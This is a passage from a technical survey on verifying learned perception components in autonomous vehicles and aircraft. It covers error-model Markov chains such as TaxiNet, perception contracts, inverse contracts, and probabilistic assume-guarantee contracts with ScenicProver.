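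Learned components can have similar tests based on examples. A traffic-light detector could come with photographs of obvious traffic lights, and the whole car would have to remain accurate on them after any other component changes. A test for the captioning program could check that its captions stay short no matter what the detector finds. Engineers can write such tests without a full specification, because they need only a partial property or a set of labelled examples.

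Tests can reveal an interaction between components but cannot prove that none exists. Liu could run every combination of five additions because there were only 32, but Rasa's 29 components would allow more than 500 million if each could be included or left out independently. Rasa's rules exclude many of these combinations, though its hundreds of adjustable parameters add others. In practice, engineers test the configurations they expect people to use, and have to repeat the tests whenever they replace a component.

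Some engineers continue this testing after installation. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes a procedure for upgrading learned components in robots and similar systems. Engineers check that the new version is compatible, try it in a sandbox, and run it in "shadow" alongside the old version without letting it control anything. After activating it, they monitor the system and can return to the old version if results get worse.

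Being able to return to an earlier version is useful even when the new component's job is to correct errors. *AgentModernize* (2026) describes a system in which agents rewrite old business software and a validator sends back corrections. In three scenarios, the corrections raised the score from 0% to between 25% and 53.3%. In two others, they introduced further errors, and the score fell from 75.8% to 12.1% and from 28.9% to 0%. The paper recommends returning to the best version so far instead of always keeping the latest, which is possible only if the developers can test which version is best.

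## Specifying a perception component by its effect on the control loop

Some perception components are easier to specify than a captioning program. They estimate a physical quantity, so there is a right answer, and the quantity matters only because a controller will act on it. For example, nobody can write a rule for identifying which arrays of pixels show an aircraft three metres left of a taxiway's centre line, but anyone with surveying equipment can measure whether it is there. If the position estimate is off by 20 centimetres, the aircraft will still stay on a taxiway 16 metres wide. Engineers can therefore leave the image out of the specification and ask which errors in the estimate the rest of the system tolerates.

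The rest of the system consists of a controller, ordinary code that turns a reading into a steering command, and the dynamics, the equations that give the vehicle's next state. If s is the true state and ŝ the reading, the controller g chooses the action g(ŝ), and the dynamics f give the next state f(s, g(ŝ)). The camera takes its next image from that state, which closes the loop. The harm an error does in this loop depends on where the vehicle is. Steering the wrong way for a moment is harmless in the middle of a taxiway but may be disastrous at its edge.

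Engineers usually know f and g well enough to write them down, so they lack only a description of how ŝ relates to s. One way to describe this is to give each possible reading a probability, and another is to list the acceptable readings for each true state.

### From misreadings to a probability of failure

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replace the camera and the neural network with a table of probabilities. They divide the vehicle's possible positions into a finite number of states and run the network on images whose true state they know. Let C[k, k′] be the number of images with true state k that the network reads as k′. Developers call this table a confusion matrix and often compute it anyway. Dividing each entry by the total of its row gives an estimate of the probability of reading k′ when the truth is k:

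α(k, k′) = C[k, k′] / Σⱼ C[k, j].

Each reading leads to one action, and each action to one next state. The probability of moving from s to s′ is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all readings that have this effect:

P(s, s′) = Σₖ α(s, k) · [f(s, g(k)) = s′],

where the bracket is again 1 if true and 0 if false. The result is a Markov chain, a system in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. A probabilistic model checker, a program that analyses such chains, then computes the probability of ever reaching a failure state. The size of the network makes no difference to this calculation.

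Suppose an aircraft can be on the centre line, near the edge or off the taxiway, and that it cannot return once it is off. A test set has 1,000 images taken from the centre line and 200 taken from near the edge. The component misclassifies 50 of the centre-line images as "edge" and 20 of the edge images as "line".

| True state | Reading | Probability | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
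| Line | "line" | 0.95 | Go straight | Line |
| Line | "edge" | 0.05 | Turn | Edge |
| Edge | "edge" | 0.90 | Turn back | Line |
| Edge | "line" | 0.10 | Go straight | Off the taxiway |

An aircraft that starts on the line can fail after two steps, with probability 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. For longer journeys, let lₜ and eₜ be the probabilities of being on the line and near the edge after t steps. Then

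lₜ₊₁ = 0.95 lₜ + 0.90 eₜ and eₜ₊₁ = 0.05 lₜ,

and 0.10 eₜ is lost off the taxiway at each step. Over 20 steps the losses add up to 8.7%.

Halving the misreadings on the line or halving those near the edge lowers this figure to about 4.5%. The first repair raises accuracy much more, because it corrects 25 test images and the second corrects only 10, but the two do about equally well at keeping the aircraft on the taxiway.

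### TaxiNet

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the method to TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line. The researchers divided the distances into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, and the angles into three. The system fails if the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

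On 11,108 test images from Boeing, the network chose the right distance band 62.4% of the time and the right angle band 70.0% of the time. These are the counts for the angle:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

The first row adds up to 7,035, so in the chain, an aircraft that points straight ahead has a probability of 0.675 of being read correctly and 0.304 of being read as pointing left. The 211 images in the last row are more dangerous, because if the aircraft points right and the network reads "left", the controller may turn it further to the right.

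The chain's code is public, so anyone can work out its first steps by hand. An aircraft that starts on the centre line and points straight has a 27% chance of an unnecessary right turn at the first step. That turn leaves it right of the line and pointing right, where it has a 3.7% chance of turning right again and passing the limit of 35 degrees. The probability that the aircraft fails in this way within two steps is the product of the two, about 1%. A model checker can follow all the paths through 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

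The system was also tested with a run-time monitor. The monitor uses rules about the network's internal activity, extracted from a separate set of images, that tend to hold when the network's reading is wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image triggers a rule, the system discards it and takes another, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. The monitor rejected 17.9% of the test images. On the rest, the share of right-pointing aircraft that the network read as pointing left fell from 10.7% to 4.8%, and the two-step risk fell from about 1% to 0.4%.

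The benefit may be smaller in practice. In the chain, every new image has the same 82.1% chance of passing the monitor, even if the previous nine failed, but low sun that spoils one image will probably spoil the next too.

### What the error model assumes

The same problem affects the readings. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images for each state are independent samples from the conditions of use, and that those conditions do not change. The chain then draws a new reading at every step, as if consecutive images were unrelated.

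In the small example, suppose the component makes no errors in good light, but in bad light it misreads 10% of images on the line and 20% of those near the edge. If half of all images come from each kind of light, the pooled error rates are 5% and 10%, as before, and the chain again gives an 8.7% risk of failure. But if every journey takes place entirely in one kind of light, the risk is zero for journeys in good light and 30% for those in bad light, an average of 15%. The pooled model understates the risk because a failure takes two errors in a row, and all the errors occur on the journeys in bad light.

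The chain also handles rare errors poorly. The network never read a left-pointing aircraft as pointing right in 2,101 images, so the chain assigns this error zero probability. By the rule of three discussed earlier, the true rate could be as high as 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues addressed this uncertainty with a second tool, which computes a confidence interval for the probability of failure from the raw counts. In two hours it could analyze no more than four steps, and even that required leaving out the errors that never occurred in the data.

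### A separate model for each condition

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, re-examined the TaxiNet images and found that they mixed two very different conditions, bright and dark. The network read the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. In dark images where the aircraft was on the line and pointing straight, the network read it as pointing left more often (621 images) than it read it correctly (499).

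The analysis used one chain for each kind of light, and the aircraft travelled for two stretches of 20 steps. The starting distribution had to put at least 90% of its probability on the centre line with a straight heading. The table gives the chance of failure for the worst starting distribution that meets this condition.

| Light in the two stretches | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
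| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled data throughout | 30.7% |

An engineer who saw only the pooled figure would probably reject the system. Given the separate figures, the engineer might instead restrict it to daylight as a first step. Watson and colleagues warn that their chains are high-level simplifications and that readers should take the absolute probabilities "with a grain of salt", but the difference between bright and dark conditions is too large to depend on such details of the model.

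Their method also makes it cheap to analyse new sequences. For each stretch, they compute a matrix A with the probabilities of ending in each safe state and a list b with the probability of failing from each starting state. For two stretches in a row, the probabilities of failure are

b₁ + A₁b₂,

because the aircraft either fails in the first stretch or survives it and fails in the second. Once they have A and b for bright and dark, they can string the two together in any order without running the model checker again.

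If the order of the stretches isn't known in advance, a more general rule gives an upper bound on the probability of failure. Suppose that, from some set of starting conditions, every kind of stretch fails with probability at most ε, and that aircraft that survive a stretch always end it back in that set. Then k stretches in any order fail with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. Watson and colleagues proved this for TaxiNet in an unknown mixture of bright and dark, with ε = 0.306. After five stretches the bound is 84%, which is too high to be of much use. The bound is more useful when the component is reliable. For a simulated model racing car on straight track, ε is 0, so the car never fails however long the straight is. On bends, the same car failed in up to 33.8% of runs with four left turns and 6.9% with four right turns.

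Splitting the data removes the dependence caused by lighting, provided someone anticipated that lighting would matter and collected images for each condition. Within a condition, the chain still assumes that readings depend only on the current state. It also models the change from bright to dark as instantaneous, and Watson and colleagues leave gradual changes such as dusk to future work.

### Confidence bounds and a check on new data

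*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) deals with limited data by replacing each probability in the chain with an interval. The fewer images there are for a state, the wider its intervals. The model checker finds the values inside the intervals that make failure most likely. The resulting guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − α in the data, the system reaches its goal safely with probability at least 1 − β.

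The worst-case search makes these guarantees conservative. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a waypoint within 100 steps without hitting a barrier, using only an estimate of the waypoint's position. Peper and colleagues proved a success rate of at least 69% from the farthest starting point, with 95% confidence. In four simulated tests of 1,000 runs each, the agent succeeded every time. The proven rate also depends on how finely the engineers divide the space. In a separate comparison, shrinking the grid squares from side 1 to side 0.5 raised the rate from 3.6% to 99.98%.

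To check whether a guarantee still applies somewhere new, they collect fresh readings there. For each square of the grid, they use the new counts to work out the range of plausible error rates and how much of that range lies inside the old intervals. This share is their confidence that the old model still describes the component in that square. In four tests with unchanged conditions, the median confidence across all squares was between 65% and 78%. In ten tests with a large constant error added to the readings, the median was zero, and the agent's success rate was between 2.5% and 50.5%.

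The separation is clear, but the researchers left out smaller shifts because they could not establish whether these counted as new conditions. An engineer is more likely to need help with mild shifts than with ones that halve the success rate. Using the median is also a weakness, because a median of 70% can occur even if confidence is zero in almost half the squares, and the dangerous squares might be among them. The theorem covers a stricter version of the check, which Peper and colleagues found too sensitive to squares with little data.

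### Perception contracts

A perception contract contains no probabilities. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a map M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of allowed readings. Let o(x, e) be the component's actual reading in state x and environment e, where e describes conditions such as light and fog. M has to meet two requirements:

- Conformance: o(x, e) ∈ M(x) for every state and every environment in a stated range.
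- Correctness: the closed loop stays inside a safe set even if, at every step, the reading could be any member of M(x).

If both hold, the real system is safe throughout the stated range. It starts in a safe state, and the correctness proof allows for its first reading. The proof therefore covers its next state too, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

Conformance is an input-output guarantee as defined at the start, except that the relation pairs readings with true states instead of with images. This change makes the guarantee possible to write down, because nobody has to say what a runway looks like.

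A larger M(x) is easier for a component to satisfy but makes the aircraft's safety harder to prove. If M(x) contains every possible reading, any component conforms, but no controller could keep the aircraft safe. The safety proof is easy when M(x) contains only the exactly correct reading, but no real component conforms. Li and colleagues search for a contract between these extremes, and shrink the range of environments when they can't find one.

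The algorithm takes a set of starting states, a range of environments and one "nominal" environment in which the system is known to work.

1. Sample states and environments, and record the component's readings.
2. Fit a contract to them. A first regression predicts the typical reading for each state, and a second finds a radius around it large enough to include a chosen share of the readings, such as 91%.
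3. Compute every state that the vehicle could reach if its readings were anywhere within that radius.
4. If all these states are safe, accept the contract for this set of starting states. If at some moment all of them are unsafe, report a counterexample.
5. If only some are unsafe, split the set of starting states in two, remove environments in which readings were far from the truth, and go back to the sampling.

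Li and colleagues prove that this procedure ends with either a contract or a genuine counterexample if three conditions hold: the component conforms to the fitted contracts, the contracts approach its actual readings as the range of environments narrows, and the system is never exactly on the border between safe and unsafe.

### Landing an aircraft and racing a drone

In the first case study, a simulated aircraft approaches a runway from 2.3 kilometres away. A neural network finds certain points of the runway in the camera image, and conventional code computes the aircraft's position and angle from them. To be safe, the aircraft has to stay inside a sequence of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point. The researchers varied the strength of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

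After 12 rounds of refinement, the algorithm had produced a contract and a map of the conditions the contract covered. It had removed most conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15 on a scale where 1.0 was nominal. It had also removed a region where the ambient light was almost nominal but the sun stood at 14 to 23 degrees to the runway, because glare there made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. With the sun at the same angle and much weaker ambient light, the network worked well, because the sun made up for the darkness. An engineer who tested light and sun angle one at a time could easily have missed both effects.

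Simulations supported the map. All 30 landings under the accepted conditions were safe, and 8 of 10 under the removed conditions were unsafe. When the researchers allowed a wider range of starting heights and distances, the algorithm found a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings that started from it failed.

In the second study, a drone had to fly through a series of gates in fog or poor light. The algorithm needed 23 rounds and accepted only a small region around clear, bright conditions. All 20 simulated flights inside that region were safe, and 19 of 20 outside it failed. The drone's software combines the current image with earlier ones, so its output depends on the drone's past path as well as its present state, which doesn't fit the definition of a contract. Li and colleagues partly compensated for this by collecting samples along the planned route.

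The safety proof requires every reading to be in the allowed set, and neither system came close. The fitted contract contained 92.4% of the readings for the aircraft and 72.4% for the drone. With n samples, a standard inequality says that the true share p is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than

p̂ − √(−ln δ / 2n),

where p̂ is the share in the sample. For the aircraft, about 34,500 samples were enough to keep the gap to one percentage point with 99.9% confidence. Strictly, this holds only for a contract that engineers choose before they draw the samples, whereas the algorithm fits its contract to the same samples. The simulated flights are better evidence, and there the shares were higher: 98.6% for the aircraft and 93.6% for the drone.

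Even at 98.6%, a typical simulated landing, with about 1,000 readings, had about 14 that the proof did not allow for. The landings were safe anyway, presumably because the proof is conservative and an occasional bad reading does little harm. But 30 successful landings rule out only a failure rate above about 10%.

### Inverse contracts

A perception contract can't be used directly during a flight, because it starts from the true state, which the vehicle doesn't know. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) therefore use an inverse contract, which takes the reading and returns a set that should contain the true state. They train a small neural network to output this set as an ellipsoid. The training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true state, and it also penalises ones that are too large, because otherwise the network could return an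 ellipsoid that covers the whole room.

In a test of this method, a real quadcopter had to find a landing pad with its camera and switch off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high. If the ellipsoid fits inside the box, the quadcopter lands at its centre. Otherwise it flies to the near surface of the ellipsoid, where it can't yet hit the pad, and takes another reading. It landed safely in all 10 trials, compared with one in 10 for a version that relied on every reading.

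The perception component in this experiment was conventional software that recognises a printed marker. Most of its error came from a delay between the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter's position, which made it easy to test the effect of changing the source of error. At the delay used in training, the true position was outside the ellipsoid in 0.19% of cases. As the researchers increased the camera's buffer from one image to five, that rate rose to 0.93%, 2.05%, 4.07% and 11.05%. Because the ellipsoids were tight enough to be useful, they did not allow for conditions absent from the training data.

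Sun and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error rate, but the bound grows with the size of the network relative to the amount of data. Their network had roughly twice as many parameters as training samples, so the test results are more informative here than the theorem.

### Correcting a car's perception as it drives

In September 2026, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, used the same idea to repair the readings of an existing component. For a reading y, they take the set of all states that could have produced it under the contract,

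M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)},

and pick the riskiest one from which the car can still stay safe. The controller then acts as if the car were in that state. If the car ahead might be anywhere from 12 to 20 metres away, for example, the controller brakes for 12.

The test used a driving simulator, in which a car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car in front. Two widely used networks, YOLO and LaneNet, supplied the readings. Three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. All 54 were safe when the controllers received the true state, but only the 9 in clear weather were safe with the networks' readings. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe. These 33 took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so the car wasn't staying safe just by driving very slowly.

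In the 12 scenarios that stayed unsafe, the true state was sometimes outside the computed set. The researchers had trained a network to approximate M⁻¹ rather than calculating it from a contract, and on test data its sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The results also depended heavily on the controller. With the same networks in the same fog and rain, one controller accounted for nine of the 12 failures, another accounted for three, and the third was safe in every scenario. The accuracy a perception component needs therefore depends on the whole loop, including the controller.

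Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected system is safe if the set always contains the true state and if any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second condition is natural for the distance to the car in front, since braking hard enough for a 12-metre gap is also enough for a 20-metre one. It is harder to satisfy for the position in the lane. A car at the left edge and a car at the right edge are equally far from the centre, but steering that keeps one on the road would take the other off it. If the fog is so thick that the set includes both edges, choosing the riskiest state doesn't help.

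### What is proven and what is tested

All of these methods prove something about the loop and leave a statement about the component to be tested.

| Method | Proven | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Error model | The probability of failure, given the error rates | The error rates, and that readings depend only on the current state and condition |
| Error model with intervals | A lower bound on safety, at a stated confidence | That new surroundings still match the intervals |
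| Perception contract | No failures in the stated range, if every reading is allowed | How many readings are allowed |
| Correction with an inverse contract | No failures, if the set always contains the truth and the ordering by risk is sound | How often the set contains the truth |

A contract gives a stronger guarantee than an error model and does not assume that errors are independent. Low sun might make the component err in the same direction a hundred times in a row, and the proof would still hold as long as each reading stayed in the allowed set. Such a run of errors would violate the error model's independence assumption.

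The contract's weakness is that it guarantees nothing once a reading falls outside the set. Păsăreanu and colleagues object that a probability of conformance doesn't translate into a probability that the system is safe. Multiplying the probabilities for individual readings doesn't solve this. If each of 1,000 readings in a landing independently had a 98.6% chance of being allowed, fewer than one landing in a million would have no forbidden readings, so the theorem would cover almost no landings. An error model still produces a numerical result when some errors are large, because it counts them along with the small ones. Contracts that state a probability from the outset aim for some of the advantages of both approaches, and they also let engineers combine several components.

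For a system like the landing aircraft, a contract seems more useful for finding bad conditions than for certifying good ones. The simulations confirmed that glare and darkness were real problems, and this did not require perfect conformance to the contract. An error model is better for comparing designs or estimating risk, if engineers first separate out the conditions in which errors come in runs.

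### From a safety target to a component requirement

The same calculations can also derive a component's allowed error rate from an acceptable level of risk. In the small taxiway example, suppose the operator accepts a 1% chance of leaving the taxiway within 20 steps, and the misreading rate on the line stays at 5%. The component may then misread at most about 1.1% of images near the edge, where it now misreads 10%. A supplier can work to this requirement. The test set is too small to verify it, however, because even if the component read all 200 edge images correctly, its true error rate there could still be 1.5%.

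Pai does this for the system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs, starting from aviation rules. Regulators set a maximum probability for each kind of failure according to its severity. Traditionally these limits apply to hardware, while software developers have to follow a process that is more rigorous when failures would be more severe. Pai expects regulators to require numerical limits for learned components as well.

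In his example the pilot remains the main safeguard and the warning is an extra one, so losing it counts as a minor failure, for which the limit is 1 in 1,000 flight hours. An analysis of all the ways the warning could fail allots 4 failures in 10,000 flights to missed signs. An aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight, so the limit per sign is half that, the 1 in 5,000 mentioned earlier.

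The aircraft's motion determines how many images the detector gets. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and the camera has to recognise a sign from 85 metres away. The aircraft covers 46 metres in the 3 seconds the pilot needs to react, and braking takes another 20 metres. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, which is enough for the 12 images in Pai's design. If the detector has to find the sign in 6 of the 12, and if misses were independent, it could miss the sign in up to about 12% of images and still meet the limit.

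This figure holds for one aircraft at one speed. At 35 knots, reaction and braking together would take 81 of the 85 metres. The detector would have time for about two images before the pilot had to be warned, so it could not use six images to find the sign, however accurate it was.

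## Contracts that hold with a stated probability

The safety proof for the landing aircraft required every reading to lie in the allowed set, but more than one in a hundred fell outside it. Ordinary contracts also allow no exceptions. Engineers who expect a learned component to fail occasionally need contracts that allow for this, and rules for working out what several such contracts guarantee together. Researchers have attached the probability to different parts of a contract, and its meaning depends on which part they chose.

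### Where the probability goes

In *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, Delahaye and Caillaud put the probability on the component's inputs. The contract marks some inputs as random and gives the probability of each history of their values, while the other inputs can take any values. A component satisfies the contract "with level β" if, with probability at least β, the random inputs take values for which the component cannot break the contract, whatever values the other inputs take. A customer can therefore tell a supplier how often each kind of input will occur and ask for a component that complies in 90% of runs. This suits a frozen image detector, whose errors depend only on the images it receives.

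When two such components are joined, their levels multiply, so components that satisfy their contracts with levels 0.9 and 0.95 together satisfy the composite contract with level 0.855. The proof requires the two sets of random inputs to be separate and independent. This excludes the common case where an engineer connects a camera to a controller that treats the camera's errors as random noise. To join the two, the engineer has to stop treating that input as random, so the controller must handle anything the camera might send. A follow-up paper, *Probabilistic Contracts*, extends the approach to availability and shows how to check such contracts with standard verification methods.

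*Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (Li, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2017) includes the probability in the assumption and the guarantee. One of its examples is a building whose rooms must be at a comfortable temperature with a probability above 80% at any time of day. A given building either meets this requirement or doesn't, so the contract either holds or fails, and the ordinary definition of refinement still applies.

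The 80% applies to each moment separately. A building that is comfortable with 80% probability at every hour could be comfortable for a whole day with any probability from 0% to 80%, depending on how the uncomfortable hours are spread across days. Li, Nuzzo and colleagues check their contracts by turning them into optimisation problems, and have used this method to design controllers for an aircraft's electrical system. The method needs equations for the system and its noise, which engineers have for a power network but not for a neural network that processes photographs.

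### Traces and evidence in ScenicProver

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for systems in which engineers can prove properties of some components but can only test others. The tool extends Scenic, a programming language for describing random traffic scenes and other environments.

Each component has an interface that lists its inputs, outputs, sensor readings and actions, and their types. A car's throttle controller, for example, takes a distance and a speed, both decimal numbers, and returns a throttle setting. The code inside may be a few lines of arithmetic or a neural network that nobody can analyse. A simulation produces a trace, which records the state of the surroundings and of every component at each time step.

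The assumption A and the guarantee G are formulas in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic. The guarantee for a safety filter on the throttle is roughly

always (next distance ≤ buffer + 0.1 ⟹ next throttle = −1),

where −1 means full braking. Every trace either satisfies such a formula or does not. A trace τ satisfies the contract if "A implies G" is true of it, and the contract's score is the probability that a random trace does so:

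P(τ ⊨ (A ⟹ G)).

Engineers can rarely calculate this score exactly, so each piece of evidence supplies a lower bound p and a confidence c, such as "at least 95%, with 99.9% confidence". If a component is too complex to analyse, the tool simulates it in random scenes, counts the traces that satisfy the contract, and converts the count into a lower bound with a standard statistical formula. For simple code, an engineer can write a proof in Lean 4, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Such a proof gives p = 1 in any surroundings. Engineers can also enter a bound they have good reason to believe, such as a supplier's promise, and the tool labels it "assumed" in its final report.

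### Combining the bounds

When an engineer joins two components whose contracts have bounds p₁ and p₂ and confidences c₁ and c₂, the composite contract gets

p = p₁ + p₂ − 1, c = c₁ · c₂.

If one contract fails in at most 5% of traces and the other in at most 1%, at least one of them fails in at most 6%, so both hold in at least 94%. The 6% is the worst case, in which the failures never coincide, so the rule doesn't require the components to fail independently. The confidences multiply because Vin and colleagues assume that engineers gather each piece of evidence independently. A proven contract has p₂ = 1, so it doesn't weaken the combined bound. A contract's bound also applies to any contract it refines.

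Vin and colleagues add a new operation, the weak merge, for two contracts that describe the same component under different conditions. The merged contract assumes that A₁ or A₂ holds and guarantees G₁ or G₂. Its bound is a weighted average,

p = p₁ · P(A₁) + p₂ · (1 − P(A₁)),

where p₁ is the bound for traces in which A₁ holds and p₂ the bound for all other traces. The price is a weaker guarantee. If a sensor is accurate to 0.1 metres in sunshine and to 1 metre in rain, the merged contract promises only 1 metre. Nothing is lost if both contracts guarantee the same thing.

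The weak merge can save a lot of simulation. Suppose an engineer has already proven the contract for sunshine. If the starting scene is sunny, the tool counts it as a success without running it, which leaves more time to simulate scenes with rain.

### From three sensors to a braking distance

In the main case study, a car must stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front. A radar, a laser and a camera each estimate the distance, and the perception system outputs the median of the three estimates. The radar's supplier guarantees an error of at most 0.1 metres if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide. The laser's supplier guarantees the same accuracy when there is no rain or snow. The camera stands for a learned component and has no guarantee.

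If the radar and the laser are both accurate, the median of the three readings is accurate whatever the camera reads. Suppose the true distance is 20 metres, the radar reads 19.95 and the laser 20.08. If the camera reads 35 metres, the median is 20.08, and if it reads 3 metres, the median is 19.95. Two of the three readings are within 0.1 metres of the true distance, so the middle one must be too. Vin and colleagues proved the necessary property of the median in Lean. Together with the suppliers' promises, this proof gives the perception system a contract with p = 1 whenever both sensors are within their rated conditions, which holds in 35% of scenes. For the other 65%, simulation tests of the perception system gave a lower bound on p of 93.34%. A weak merge of the two contracts gave 95.59% across all conditions.

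The rest of the argument follows the signal through the car. A Lean proof shows that the controller brakes fully whenever the measured distance is too short. Vin and colleagues assume that the speedometer is exact, and that full braking slows the car by a stated amount with a probability of at least 99%. Another Lean proof shows that these contracts together keep the car more than 5 metres from the one in front. The bound for the whole system is

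0.9559 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.9459,

with a confidence of 0.999 × 0.999, or 99.8%.

The second case study is a simulated drone that has to fly along a wall. It must never come within 1 metre of the wall or the floor, but must approach either surface when it is far away. It combines satellite positioning, which is reliable when reception is good, with a camera-based estimate of its movement, which is reliable in light wind. In 53% of scenes, all the sensors and the drone's motors are within their rated conditions. Vin and colleagues proved the contract for those scenes from assumed bounds on sensor and motor errors. They simulated only the remaining 47%.

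They compared each analysis with a baseline that had the same testing time but did not use the suppliers' promises.

| System and testing time | Baseline | With suppliers' promises |
|---|---|---|
| Car, 15 minutes | 82.62% | 93.27% |
| Car, 8 hours | 91.55% | 94.59% |
| Drone, 8 hours | 99.61% | 99.81% |

The car's analysis reached a higher bound in 15 minutes than its baseline did in 8 hours. The drone's analysis reached a bound of 99.64% in 4 hours, also higher than its baseline's after 8 hours.

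### What produced the gains

No simulated drone flight failed in either analysis, so the limits on the failure rate at a given confidence depend only on the number of scenes, n. At 99.9% confidence, the rule of three's 3/n becomes about 6.9/n, which limits the failure rate to 0.39% for the baseline's 1,752 flights and 0.19% for the other analysis's 3,718 scenes. The tool simulated only 1,738 of those 3,718 scenes and accepted the other 1,980 because the assumed bounds covered them. An operator who flies only in poor reception or strong wind doesn't benefit from the lower limit, because the limit for such flights is 0.40%.

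The result for the car is harder to interpret. Its baseline tests whether the perception system stays accurate and assumes the same 99% for the brakes. A reading off by more than 0.1 metres counts as a failure even if the car would have stopped in time, so testing the braking distance directly might have given a higher figure.

The two analyses' failure counts also conflict. Outside the rated conditions, 197 of 3,643 runs failed, or 5.4%. If the sensors never failed inside those conditions, about 3.6% of all runs should have failed, but in the baseline 220 of 3,594 did, or 6.1%. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference, because the baseline's confidence interval implies that the perception system is accurate in at most 95.2% of runs, while the other analysis implies at least 95.6%. The simulated sensors may sometimes fail where their suppliers guarantee they won't, which an analysis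 that skips those scenes could not detect, or the two tests may have differed in some other way. If both tests had shown the lower failure rate, accepting scenes without simulation would have raised the bound by only about 0.2 percentage points instead of 3.

Neither case study includes a trained model. The car's "camera" adds random noise to the true distance, and the drone's position estimates are the true position plus errors typical of each sensor. The studies are therefore evidence about the rules for combining bounds, but not about how high a bound a real detector would reach.

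### "A implies G" and "G given A"

Under an ordinary contract, a run in which the assumption fails does not count against the component. ScenicProver's score therefore counts every such run as a success, and Delahaye and Caillaud's levels work the same way.

Suppose a car's contract has the assumption "a pedestrian steps into the road" and the guarantee "the car stops in time". In 1,000 simulated runs, a pedestrian steps out in 100, and the car fails to stop in 50 of those. Only these 50 runs violate the contract, so

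P(A ⟹ G) = 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, but P(G | A) = 50/100 = 0.5.

The contract holds in 95% of runs, yet the car hits half the pedestrians. In general, if the implication has probability s, then

P(G | A) = 1 − (1 − s) / P(A),

so nobody can work out the conditional probability from the score without knowing how often the assumption holds.

This affects the 94.59% figure for the braking system, whose contract assumes, among other things, that the car starts from rest, that both cars stay at or below 5.4 metres per second, and that neither speeds up or slows down too sharply. Vin and colleagues do not report how often these conditions hold. If they hold in every run, the car keeps its distance in at least 94.6% of the runs that meet them. If they hold in half of runs, the bound falls to 89.2%, and if they hold in a tenth, to 45.9%.

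The bound for the perception system doesn't have this problem, because the merged contract covers both the rated conditions and everything else, so it has no assumption that could fail. In the drone study, the assumption held in every simulated flight, so the two measures agree. ScenicProver also reports how many test runs violated a contract's assumption, so users can calculate the conditional probability for any contract they test directly. They can't do this for the braking system's contract, because Vin and colleagues derived it by proof from the contracts of the system's parts.

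The implication score is the right measure for someone responsible for every run in surroundings like the test's. A company that expects a million such journeys can conclude that its cars will fail to stop for a pedestrian on about 50,000 of them. Implication scores are also easy to combine, because the failure rates all refer to the same set of runs and can be added.

The conditional probability is the right measure when the assumption will hold more or less often in use than it did in testing. In a city centre where pedestrians step out in 80% of runs, the same car's implication score drops from 0.95 to 0.6, while the conditional probability stays at 0.5 as long as the pedestrians behave in the same way. The conditional probability is also better for comparing two detectors whose suppliers tested them in different places.

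Neither measure covers runs in which assumption A fails, so a customer who needs G in every run must also know how often A holds. If A holds in 10% of runs, a score of 0.95 guarantees G in only 5% of all runs.

### Chaining conditional guarantees

Conditional guarantees can also be composed. *Formally verifying decompositions of stochastic specifications* (Hampus and Nyberg, 2024) gives the example of a power supply with a backup. The main supply's specification allows at most a 30% probability of failure within 6 hours. The backup has to charge first, so its contract applies only if the main supply lasts at least 3 hours. In that case, the backup must provide power for 2 more hours with a probability of at least 80%.

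The whole system must provide power for 7 hours with a probability above 45%. The main supply lasts 6 hours with a probability of at least 70%. If it fails at any time after that, the backup extends the supply beyond 7 hours with a probability of at least 80%. The system therefore succeeds with a probability of at least

0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56,

which is more than enough. Hampus and Nyberg developed an algorithm that checks such decompositions when the components' requirements involve time limits and the dependence between components doesn't form a loop.

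The multiplication works because the backup's 80% applies to every time of failure after the third hour. An average of 80% over those times would not be enough, since the backup might do well if the failure happens after 4 hours and badly if it happens after 6.

That requirement is reasonable for a backup battery that fails at random, but too strict for a frozen detector if the input is the image itself. The detector always gives the same result for a given image, so promising 80% for every image amounts to promising 100%. A useful conditional guarantee has to condition on something less specific than the image, such as the weather.

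### A separate belief for each situation

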